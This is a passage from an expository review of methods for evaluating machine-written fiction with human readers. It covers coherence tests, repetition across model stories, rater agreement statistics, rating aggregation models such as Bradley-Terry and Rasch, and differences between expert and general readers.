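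Totals varied most from reader to reader for the original endings and least for the collaborative ones. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI mainly makes quality more even instead of raising it. They also call the collaborative endings the least original, but the ranking didn't cover originality. That claim comes from two discussion groups with seven people in all.

Ranking was also a lot of work for the readers. The texts totalled over 73,000 Japanese syllables, and readers took between 60 and 150 minutes. Anyone who finished in an hour had to read more than 1,200 syllables a minute while comparing endings, which is probably too fast for careful reading. Tired readers tend to rank more randomly, which would pull all four averages towards 2.5.

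### Questions about the story

Another approach avoids asking for an opinion at all. If a story makes sense, readers should be able to answer questions about what happened in it. In an early version from 2010, researchers checked readers' answers against those that the story-writing program expected. Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, removed the need for an answer key. They ask true-or-false questions and measure how much readers disagree. If a share p of readers answers "true", the disagreement on that question is

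H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when readers split evenly. Suppose ten people read a story about a lighthouse. Nine say the keeper knew about the storm, so H is 0.47 for that question. Five say the lamp was still lit at the end, so H is 1 for that one. The story's score is the average, 0.73, and a lower score indicates a more coherent story.

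Castricato and colleagues tested this by damaging coherent texts. They took nine short passages by authors such as Tolstoy and nine plot outlines from a book of stock plots. In copies of the passages, four paid participants replaced adjectives and adverbs with their opposites. In copies of the outlines, the researchers shuffled three of the plot points, which could put a burglar's birth after he got away with a crime. Other people wrote 10 to 15 questions for each text. Each of the 180 readers saw only originals or only damaged copies, so that nobody could use an original to correct its copy.

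As expected, readers disagreed more on average about the damaged copies. Castricato and colleagues report no significance test and say that none applies to entropy. However, they could have compared each original's score with its copy's and checked how often randomly swapping the scores within the nine pairs gave as large a difference. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the questions, and they tested nothing longer than about ten sentences.

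Even with good questions, the method measures coherence, not literary quality. A dull story with a clear sequence of events would score well. Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* might score badly, because readers have argued for over a century about whether its ghosts are real.

Researchers can also let readers edit the text. Castricato and colleagues describe methods that count readers' corrections or measure how much of a machine's draft a writer keeps. The edits show exactly which sentences failed, but making them takes a lot of effort. When Clark and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite machine texts, fewer than 30 per cent stayed with the task.

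### Sameness across stories

All of these formats can miss repetition across stories. A reader who sees only one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may like it and have no way to notice the repetition. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from GPT-5.4-Mini, OLMo 7B Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, all available in April 2026. They gave each model five very similar requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Just over half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5 per cent contained "Elias", and 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, mostly names and professions. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

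Such bare requests leave every choice to the model, so the problem is probably smaller for people who specify a genre and main character. The tests also used the companies' smaller models, although Hamilton and Mimno observed similar patterns in larger versions and with more complex prompts.

Counting words can't show whether readers would find the stories alike, so Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked people to read three stories written for the same prompt and say which of two was closer to the third. This is easier than rating originality, and two people gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time. The human stories came from Reddit. They paired stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, to avoid pairs in which one writer had borrowed from the other.

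When the third story was by a model, people chose a different model's story over a human one as the closer match 91 per cent of the time. When the third story was by a person, they still chose the model's story over another human one 73 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. An automatic version of the test, with ten models including Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and GPT-5.2 (2025), gave 69 per cent.

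Machine stories are closer to human stories than human stories are to each other, probably because human stories spread out in many directions while the models' stories stay near the middle. A story in the middle is fairly close to all the others, just as a town in the centre of a country is closer to most towns than they are to each other.

Two stories by one model should arguably be compared with two by one author, who might also repeat a favourite plot. But this doesn't explain why different companies' models resemble each other.

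More varied prompts may make stories less alike. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that giving the model a different author's biography each time, along with detailed instructions, lowered the average similarity between stories from 0.682 to 0.580. Stories with the same biography had a similarity of 0.71, so the prompts apparently accounted for much of the variety. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or raising the temperature, made little difference.

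Ratings of single stories can mislead because they don't measure how similar the stories are to each other. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment in which help from AI improved individual writers' stories but made them more alike. Average ratings would have shown only the improvement.

The simplest way to reveal similarities between a system's stories is to give each reader several of them. Some of the experts in *Art or Artifice?* began to recognise recurring phrases such as "inky sky" after a few groups of stories. Researchers can also have a model continue one opening many times and look for events that recur. *Echoes in AI* (2025) does this with 100 GPT-4 continuations of a short piece by Kafka. For *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), experts divided five continuations by the same Chinese model into setting, characters and plot, which shows where they repeat each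 other.

### Novels

Readers who judge only a short text can also miss faults that take time to develop. Over 300 pages, a model might write about a dead character as if they were still alive, drop a subplot or repeat the same quarrel in every chapter. Random excerpts would rarely reveal these faults, because each page could be fine on its own.

The main obstacle to having experts judge whole novels is cost. At 240 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes more than six hours to read. At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, each expert would cost $200 to $250 per novel. Having three experts read each of twenty novels, ten from each of two systems, would cost at least $12,000, compared with under $3,000 for all the readings in *Art or Artifice?*.

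Budgets limit even well-designed studies of long fiction. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares human and machine translations of 15 recent novels, but its budget covered only two readers per book. It also uses excerpts, and notes that pacing and narrative voice may change over a longer reading. Liu and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative, a model trained on readers' published reviews to judge whole books. But those reviews are mostly of books by people, so someone would still have to read some machine-written novels to the end to check the model's judgements.

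## How ratings are combined

The usual way to turn readers' ratings into a result, such as a ranking of systems, is to average all the ratings each system received. Averaging removes much of the effect of chance, but it hides disagreement among readers and can score a story above one that most of them preferred.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check how much readers agree before they combine the ratings. The share of identical ratings is a poor measure of agreement, because two readers who give almost every story a 3 will often match by chance. It also counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

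Weighted kappa deals with both problems for a pair of readers. Suppose one reader gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same stories 2, 2, 4 and 4. Their ratings differ by 0.5 points on average. Pairing every rating from one reader with every rating from the other, as if they had rated at random, gives an average difference of 1.25. So

weighted kappa = 1 − 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6

This is linearly weighted kappa, which counts a two-point difference twice as much as a one-point difference. Ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, would be 0.33 for these readers.

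Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of readers, even if some of them skipped some stories. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. A value of 0.3 means that the other 0.7 comes from readers' habits and chance. Some versions ignore constant differences in strictness, so the correlation can be 1 even if one reader always gives one point less than another.

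In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked 12 chat models from early 2023 and five writing students for stories about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Each model wrote five stories and each student wrote one. Two raters scored each story out of ten on ten criteria. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48, which is usually described as moderate.

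That figure apparently covers all ten criteria together, which may make it too high. Scores for humour averaged 3.4 and those for structure and spelling 7.3. Two raters who both found the humour weak and the spelling good would agree to some extent even if they disagreed about which stories were best. The raters' total scores, which avoid this problem, correlated at 0.58. But the systems' average totals ranged from 32 to 80 out of 100, and readers agree more easily when stories differ that much in quality.

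High agreement doesn't mean that the raters are right. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected five-sentence stories from about 60 people and 60 models. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.62 to 0.90 for two expert readers, 0.43 to 0.71 for general readers, and 0.86 to 0.94 for three model judges rating creativity and similar qualities. The model judges agreed most closely, but unlike the experts, they rated the machine stories as more creative than the human ones.

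### What averaging gains

If one reader's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k similar readers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The table shows the result when one reader's reliability is 0.2.

| Readers | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.43 means that if three other readers rated the same stories, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.43. Many stories would therefore change places in the ranking. HANNA's averages of three ratings had reliabilities between 0.28 and 0.56. Going from one reader to ten increases reliability a great deal, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 takes another 20 readers per story.

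A published reliability figure can describe either one reader's ratings or the average of several readers' ratings. If five readers rated each story and the figure for a single reader is 0.43, their average has a reliability of 0.79. If 0.43 is the figure for the average, a single reader's reliability is only 0.13.

The formula assumes that readers' errors are independent, but averaging can't remove a bias that most readers share. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that general readers' creativity ratings depended largely on features such as the number of words. A hundred such readers would produce a very repeatable ranking that still favoured long stories.

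### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose three readers rate stories A and B from 1 to 5.

| Reader | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Median (middle rating) | 4 | 3 |

Two of the three readers prefer A, but B has the higher average because the third reader's preference is much stronger. This may be the right result. The third reader's 1 for A should count for a lot if they noticed that A was copied from a published story, but probably shouldn't if they give everything either a 1 or a 5.

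The median here matches the majority's rating, so it does not reflect the judgment of the reader who noticed the copying. Ismayilzada and colleagues used medians for general readers, to limit the influence of extreme ratings, and averages for experts. Medians on a five-point scale also produce many ties.

### The Authenticity Gap

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that ranking systems by their average ratings often misrepresents what readers prefer. Their argument comes from economics, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A system is a lottery because a person who asks it for a story gets one of the many it could have written. A story's utility is its value to a reader.

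Ranking by average rating assumes that a reader prefers the system with the highest average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this holds for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** The reader prefers one of any two systems or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** A reader who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
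- **Independence:** Mixing the same amount of a third system into both X and Y doesn't change which one the reader prefers.

Independence is easy to violate. A children's publisher might prefer system X to system Y when neither ever produces anything obscene. If each is mixed with a third system that occasionally does, the publisher can't use either mixture and no longer prefers one to the other.

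Combining several readers' ratings also requires their numbers to mean the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 100, one reader may give only scores between 0 and 10 and another only scores between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2003 proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging works if all readers agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give them the same values. Researchers can show raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but they can't show them the best possible story about a lighthouse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that ratings of stories can't be averaged properly. That goes a little too far, since the proof doesn't show that averaging fails whenever its condition isn't met.

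The paper claims that a rating scale can reverse the preference of even a single, perfectly consistent reader. In its invented example, the reader has a precise opinion of each story, from 0 to 5, and rounds it up to a whole number.

| | Opinion | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| System X, first story | 2.8 | 3 |
| System X, second story | 3.0 | 3 |
| **Average for X** | **2.9** | **3.0** |
| System Y, first story | 2.1 | 3 |
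| System Y, second story | 3.1 | 4 |
| **Average for Y** | **2.6** | **3.5** |

The reader thinks X is better but gives Y the higher average rating. This can happen only if the reader's average opinions of the two systems differ by less than one point, as they often do when a new system is a small improvement on an old one. But the proof doesn't show that reversals are common, and over hundreds of stories, rounding would usually raise both averages by about the same amount. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, which makes the rounding much finer.

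### Asking about whole systems

For stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a different procedure, system-level probabilistic assessment:

1. Each reader reads several stories by each system, preferably written for the same prompts.
2. The reader estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that system X is a better writer than system Y.
3. As an optional check, the reader also estimates the chance that Y is better than X. The researcher excludes anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110.
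4. The researcher averages the answers and tests whether the result differs from 50.

Readers can thus decide for themselves how much one terrible story should count against four good ones.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this with four sizes of GPT-3 (2020), from smallest to largest ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowd workers each read stories written for five WritingPrompts prompts by the four models and by people, without being told which were human. The workers judged the stories using both the new procedure and ratings from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one. They also expected human writers to beat ada but not to differ from davinci, because Clark and colleagues had found that people couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from human writing. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

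| Comparison | Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | babbage | 68.8%* | +0.64* |
| curie and babbage | curie | 63.0%* | +0.32 |
| davinci and curie | davinci | 57.5%* | +0.24 |
| human and ada | human | 58.0%* | +0.82* |
| human and davinci | no difference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

The new procedure gave the expected result in all five comparisons, while the ratings did so in only two. However, the ratings put the four models in the right order. They also favoured davinci over the human writers, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider probably wrong. But readers who cannot tell two kinds of writing apart may still prefer one of them. The human stories were by Reddit users, and readers may have preferred davinci's. If so, the ratings were right about that comparison and the new procedure failed to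 detect the preference.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also say that a shortage of readers can't explain why the ratings failed, because each test was almost certain to detect a difference of the size observed. This is hard to accept, since the observed differences of 0.32 and 0.24 would then have been significant.

The new procedure also has problems. It shows how confident readers are that one system is better, but not how much better it is. It needs many different readers who understand probability. In a similar test with images, people were surprisingly confident after seeing only one example from each system, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four.

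Averaging readers' probabilities assumes that they are directly comparable, but cautious and bold readers may express the same opinion with different numbers. If two readers say there is a 60 per cent chance that A is better and a third says 5 per cent, the average is about 42 per cent. B then wins even though most readers favour A, which can also happen when ratings are averaged.

### Harsh and lenient readers

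A simple way to correct for strictness is to subtract each reader's average from their ratings. A 3 from a reader who averages 2 becomes +1, and a 4 from a reader who averages 4.5 becomes −0.5. Researchers often also divide by the spread of the reader's ratings, so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't have more influence than someone who mostly gives ratings near the middle.

This second step can change the winner. In the example with three readers, A's ratings become +1, +1 and −1 and B's become −1, −1 and +1, so A now wins. The step assumes that the third reader gives more extreme ratings for the same strength of feeling, which the ratings alone can't show.

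Subtracting each reader's average can also remove real differences between stories. A reader who happened to get the worst stories will have a low average without being strict. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams avoided this by giving each of their ten raters one story from every model and one by a student, so each rater's strictness affected all 13 totals equally.

The many-facet Rasch model estimates strictness along with everything else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it for scoring people's work. Applied to stories, it gives

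ln(P_k / P_k₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the reader gives rating k, and P_k₋₁ is the probability of the rating just below it. θ is the story's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, λ is the reader's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to k.

Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient reader with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3. For a harsh reader with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. Because each step has its own difficulty, the model avoids one of the objections to averaging ratings, which is that averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

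The model gives each reader only one severity, so it would fit badly if a reader was hard on romance but easy on horror. Severity can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same model to ratings of hate speech, where a severe rater is slow to label a comment as hateful. The model can separate severity from quality only if readers rate some of the same stories. If one group read only system A's stories and another only system B's, no one could tell from the ratings whether A wrote better stories or had more lenient readers.

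### From comparisons to scores

Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem of severity, because a harsh reader and a lenient one can choose the same story. The Bradley-Terry model, the same one that developers use to train judges, can score whole systems from these choices. If P is the chance that a reader prefers A's story to B's, its formula can be rewritten as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = score of A − score of B

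Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in their scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 units of log-odds. Many rankings of language models instead use the Elo scale from chess, where 1 unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so A leads B by about 70 points.

After a hundred comparisons, the true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 69 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of between almost nothing and 140 points. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful, as with a trained judge's scores, so a score of 1,300 can't show that a system writes well.

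The model is efficient because it can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the differences in log-odds add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69 per cent of the time.

Ratings and comparisons sometimes rank systems in much the same order. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a long-running machine translation competition ranked systems by comparisons until 2016. Its organizers then tried ratings from 0 to 100, found that the two rankings were strongly correlated, and switched to ratings because they also show how good a system is. Translation is easier to judge than fiction, though, because raters can check the meaning against the original.

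Counting wins also ignores how much better the winning story was. If A's story is slightly better than B's in 60 comparisons and gibberish in the other 40, A still leads by 70 points, though few publishers would choose it.

### Preferences that run in circles

The model assumes that all the systems fit on one line from worst to best. This fails if readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a circle can arise even when every reader is consistent:

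| Reader | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three systems the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, although readers split two to one in each. Averaging the ranks would also produce a three-way tie. A developer could easily conclude that readers don't care which system they get, when each reader has a clear favourite.

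The scores can also depend on which pairs the researcher tested. If A usually beats B, and readers compared A with B often but with C rarely, A would look strong. Researchers can check for this by publishing the win rate for every pair and comparing it with the rate the model predicts. If the gaps are larger than chance would explain, a single list of scores is misleading.

The estimates from the GPT-3 experiment don't fit a single scale either, although they don't form a cycle. Adding the log-odds for each step from ada to babbage, curie, davinci and the human writers gives the human writers an 86 per cent chance of being better than ada, but readers' actual estimates averaged 58 per cent. These estimates shouldn't be converted into Elo scores, because estimated chances are not shares of wins and people may avoid extreme answers.

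### Why both readers and texts matter

A study usually aims to say something about readers and stories in general, not only those it happened to include. Mixed-effects models make this explicit by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = system's average + reader's leniency + story's own quality + remaining error

The model treats the readers as a sample of possible readers and the stories as a sample of what the system could write. It estimates how much the system's average rating would change with different readers and stories.

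Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points for readers' leniency, 0.5 for the quality of one system's stories, and 1 for the remaining error. If every reader rates every story, the standard error of the system's average, which is its typical distance from the true value, is the square root of

0.25 / stories + 0.25 / readers + 1 / (stories × readers)

| Stories | Readers | Ratings | Standard error |
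|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.09 |

With only five stories, increasing the number of readers from 10 to 1,000 helps little, and the standard error can't fall below 0.22 however many people read them. Ten readers of 50 stories give a better estimate than 1,000 readers of five, with a tenth of the ratings. Similarly, ten people can't represent the public even if they read thousands of stories.

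If the same readers rate two systems, their general leniency cancels out of the comparison. But some readers may like one system's style more than other readers do, so a good statistical model of the ratings also accounts for these preferences.

Treating related ratings as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams found that GPT-4 (2023) averaged 80.2 out of 100 and the writing students 70.1. With ten total scores for each, the difference was not statistically significant. They then treated the scores on the ten criteria as 100 separate observations for each, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher (p = 0.00031). But the ten scores that one rater gives one story are not independent, and the study still had only five stories by GPT-4 and five by students, all about Ignatius and the pterodactyl.

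### The New York Times quiz

An online quiz from 2026 is a much larger example of the same problem. According to Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published it in The New York Times on 9 March. The quiz showed five pairs of short passages, each with one by a well-known author and one by a model, and asked which was better. The model, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), had been given each author's passage and told to write its own version in its own voice. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54 per cent preferred the machine's passages.

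The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists the results for each pair as its author saw them:

| Human passage | Category in the quiz | Chose the machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | Literary fiction | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | Fantasy | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | Science writing | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | Historical fiction | 44% |
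| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | Poetry | 48% |

The machine's average share is 51 per cent. Without the Sagan pair it falls to 48 per cent, so on these figures the machine's lead comes entirely from one passage of popular science. Its average share for the three pairs of fiction is also 48 per cent.

The percentages changed as more people took the quiz, so the exact results for any pair are unreliable. On 10 March, Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded the machine ahead in four of the five pairs, with shares of up to 69 per cent.

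The 54 per cent is probably a share of people, not of choices. Comments on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* quote the message "You preferred A.I.-generated writing", which the quiz showed to some people at the end. With five pairs, everyone must choose one side at least three times. If each choice independently had a 52 per cent chance of favouring the machine, about 54 per cent of people would get that message.

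With 86,000 people, the margin of error for a percentage is only about 0.3 points, but that only accounts for how the result might change if different people read the same five pairs. Treating the pairs in the table as a random sample of possible pairs gives the machine's average share a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be from 41 to 61 per cent. Even this margin may be too small, because the newspaper chose the passages.

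FlowingData (2026) points out that such short passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer texts to still favour human writers. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read suggests that people may choose the passage they believe is human, so that the quiz partly measures guesses about authorship. The result is good evidence that many people will choose a paragraph by Claude Opus 4.5 over one by a famous author when neither has a name attached, but very weak evidence about which of them writes better stories.

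### Is disagreement noise?

Some disagreement between readers is accidental, because they were tired or misread a sentence, and some reflects taste. Asking the same readers to rate the stories again a month later could distinguish the two. If readers repeat their own ratings and still disagree with each other, their disagreement reflects taste rather than random error.

Disagreement among readers may also reflect something about the book. In *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization*, Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) studied GoodReads ratings of 7,939 novels, 591 of them canonical, from the collection that Wu and colleagues used. They compared the spread of each novel's ratings with features of its text.

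More complex novels tended to have more divided ratings. The rank correlation between perplexity and the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.13 for all the novels and 0.26 for the canonical ones. For the number of nouns and adjectives per verb, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.16. The pattern remained among novels published since 1950, so it isn't just a result of old-fashioned language.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ranks, so a novel's perplexity barely helps predict how much its readers will disagree. The cause is also uncertain. Bizzoni and colleagues suggest that difficult prose demands more effort, which some readers enjoy and others don't. But canonical novels also have more readers who didn't choose them, such as students assigned them for a course. In a larger set of about 809,000 books, those with more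 ratings had more varied ratings, probably because famous books attract more people who are less likely to enjoy them.

The average rating may also explain part of the link. A novel with an average of 4.8 out of 5 can't have many low ratings, while one with an average of 3.5 can have many high and many low ratings. Harder novels tended to have lower averages, which would make their ratings more spread out even if difficulty didn't otherwise divide readers.

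Ratings can also be widely spread without readers forming two camps. Bizzoni and colleagues used entropy as well as the standard deviation. Entropy is high when ratings are hard to predict. These two invented novels show the difference.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1s and half 5s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | 1.41 | 2.32 |

Most people would call the first novel polarising, but the second has the higher entropy. A chart of how many readers gave each rating would show the difference. It would also distinguish both novels from one that everybody rated 3, which has the same average.

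Even with these reservations, the study gives a reason not to select stories only by their average rating. Doing so might tend to remove demanding stories that a minority of readers would love and keep stories that no one dislikes.

### One ranking or several

When ratings differ between known groups of readers, researchers can publish a separate ranking for each group. When machine text came from ordinary prompting, readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred human writing, while general readers often rated the machine's higher, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). Ismayilzada and colleagues found a similar split in ratings of creativity.

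When ratings from general readers and experts are combined into a single ranking, the result depends on how many of each took part. If 60 per cent of general readers and 25 per cent of experts prefer a machine's stories to a person's, the machine ranks first in a group of 90 general readers and 10 experts, but second in a group with equal numbers of each.

| Share of experts among the readers | Overall share preferring the machine |
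|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 25% |

A study with 20 per cent experts would find that readers prefer the machine, and one with 50 per cent would find the opposite. Both would be correct about their own readers, and the results would differ only because of the share of experts, not because anyone's preferences had changed. Adding more readers wouldn't settle the question unless the mix of experts and other readers matched the intended audience.

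An overall ranking still makes sense when a developer has to choose one system for everybody. The developer can weight each group by its share of the expected audience instead of the volunteers. A literary magazine and a company making bedtime stories would need different weights and might reasonably choose different systems.

Separate rankings for different groups of readers are less precise because each uses fewer people. If 20 experts each make one choice and 25 per cent prefer the machine, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Researchers who try many ways of dividing their readers will also find some that seem to matter by chance, so they should choose the groups before looking at the results. Giving every reader a separate ranking requires many ratings from each person.

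## Expert readers and general readers

In some blind studies, readers prefer machine-written texts to the work of celebrated writers, while in others they rate the machine-written texts far lower. Two studies from 2024 illustrate these opposite results.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with imitations by GPT-3.5 (2022). *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) explains that they took five fairly short poems by each poet, avoiding the best-known ones. They then asked the model for a short poem in that poet's style and kept its first five attempts, good or bad. Each reader rated five human poems and five machine poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and overall quality. Nature Asia reports that 696 people took part, in three groups. The group that was told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the machine's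 poems more highly than the poets'.

Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024), in *Pron vs Prompt*, compared GPT-4 Turbo (2024) with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist who writes in Spanish. Pron and the model each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles. GPT-4 wrote its synopses once in Spanish and once in English, which made 180 texts. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written each one.

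The experts rated Pron well above GPT-4. His average for creativity was 1.94, about twice GPT-4's in either language. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4's English texts and 0.36 for its Spanish ones. The experts gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity only 11 times in 360 assessments, and never twice for the same text. GPT-4 scored 57 per cent higher for originality of style with Pron's titles than with its own. Pron did about equally well with both sets.

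These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies differed in almost everything: the model, the kind of text, the human writers and the readers. Most of Porter and Machery's participants had little experience of poetry, and 90.4 per cent read it a few times a year or less. Two studies with so many differences can't show that the readers account for the different results, though that is the obvious guess.

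### One preference model per reader

*The Reader is the Metric*, the source of the two coherence formulas, tries to test that guess. Marco and colleagues combined five existing datasets, for a total of 1,471 texts and 101 readers. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the machine's text over a person's in the four datasets where they make this comparison.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Choices favouring the machine |
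|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film synopses | 122 | 68 business students | Contributors to film websites | BART-large (2019) | 57.6% |
| HANNA | 1,056 | 10 crowd workers | Reddit users | Ten systems, none after 2021 | – |
| Ignatius and the pterodactyl | 65 | 10 writing students | Writing students | 12 chat models (2023) | 23.0% |
| *Pron vs Prompt* | 180 | 6 critics and scholars | Patricio Pron | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 13.1% |
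| *Art or Artifice?* | 48 | 7 experts | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (2023) | 2.2% |

(Ten experts took part in *Art or Artifice?*, but the total of 101 readers counts only seven.)

The machine's share falls as the readers become more expert. To find out what the readers valued, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, similarity between neighbouring sentences, and how much the sentiment varied. They then built a separate model of each reader's preferences:

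1. They added up all the marks a reader gave a text and rescaled the total S so that the reader's lowest total became 0 and the highest became 1: preference = (S − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
2. For every two texts that the reader had scored differently, they subtracted one text's 17 feature values from the other's.
3. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from those differences which text the reader preferred.
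4. They measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions, which gave every reader a profile of 17 weights.
5. They sorted the profiles into two groups of similar readers, without telling the program who was an expert.

Suppose a reader gives three stories 20, 26 and 32 points. These scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives preference values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the highest-rated story has sentences five words longer than the lowest-rated and a gloomier tone, those differences go into one training example. Because of the rescaling, a harsh reader and a generous one can have the same profile.

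The two groups largely matched the readers' backgrounds. Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one group, which Marco and colleagues call surface-focused. For this group, the most useful features were sentence length, complex grammar, variety of vocabulary and readability. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other group, for which variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes of sentiment mattered more. The writing students were split between the two.

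The experts and the general readers mostly judged different texts, so their profiles may reflect the texts as much as the readers. The film synopses were only about 80 words long, or roughly three sentences. Sentiment can hardly rise and fall in so short a text, so the business students had little opportunity to show whether they cared about such changes.

The experts' profiles have the opposite problem, because the model can't separate the reasons for a preference from features that merely accompany it. In *Pron vs Prompt*, GPT-4's synopses had an average sentiment of 0.78, which is very positive, while Pron's averaged 0.05, close to neutral. The critics nearly always preferred Pron, so sentiment would help predict their choices even if they never noticed it. The same is true of any other feature on which Pron and GPT-4 differ.

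The shares in the table have a similar weakness, since the more expert readers also compared the machines with stronger human writers. The machine's share could have fallen from 57.6 to 2.2 per cent even if all the readers had identical taste. The writing students' 23 per cent also combines 12 different models, some small and weak, although the same students gave GPT-4 (2023) a higher average score than they gave their fellow students. That lead came largely from following instructions. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams found that more than half of GPT-4's ten-point advantage came from two of the ten criteria, the handling of the epic genre and of the combat scene, while the human writers scored slightly higher for creativity.

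### The same texts for both groups

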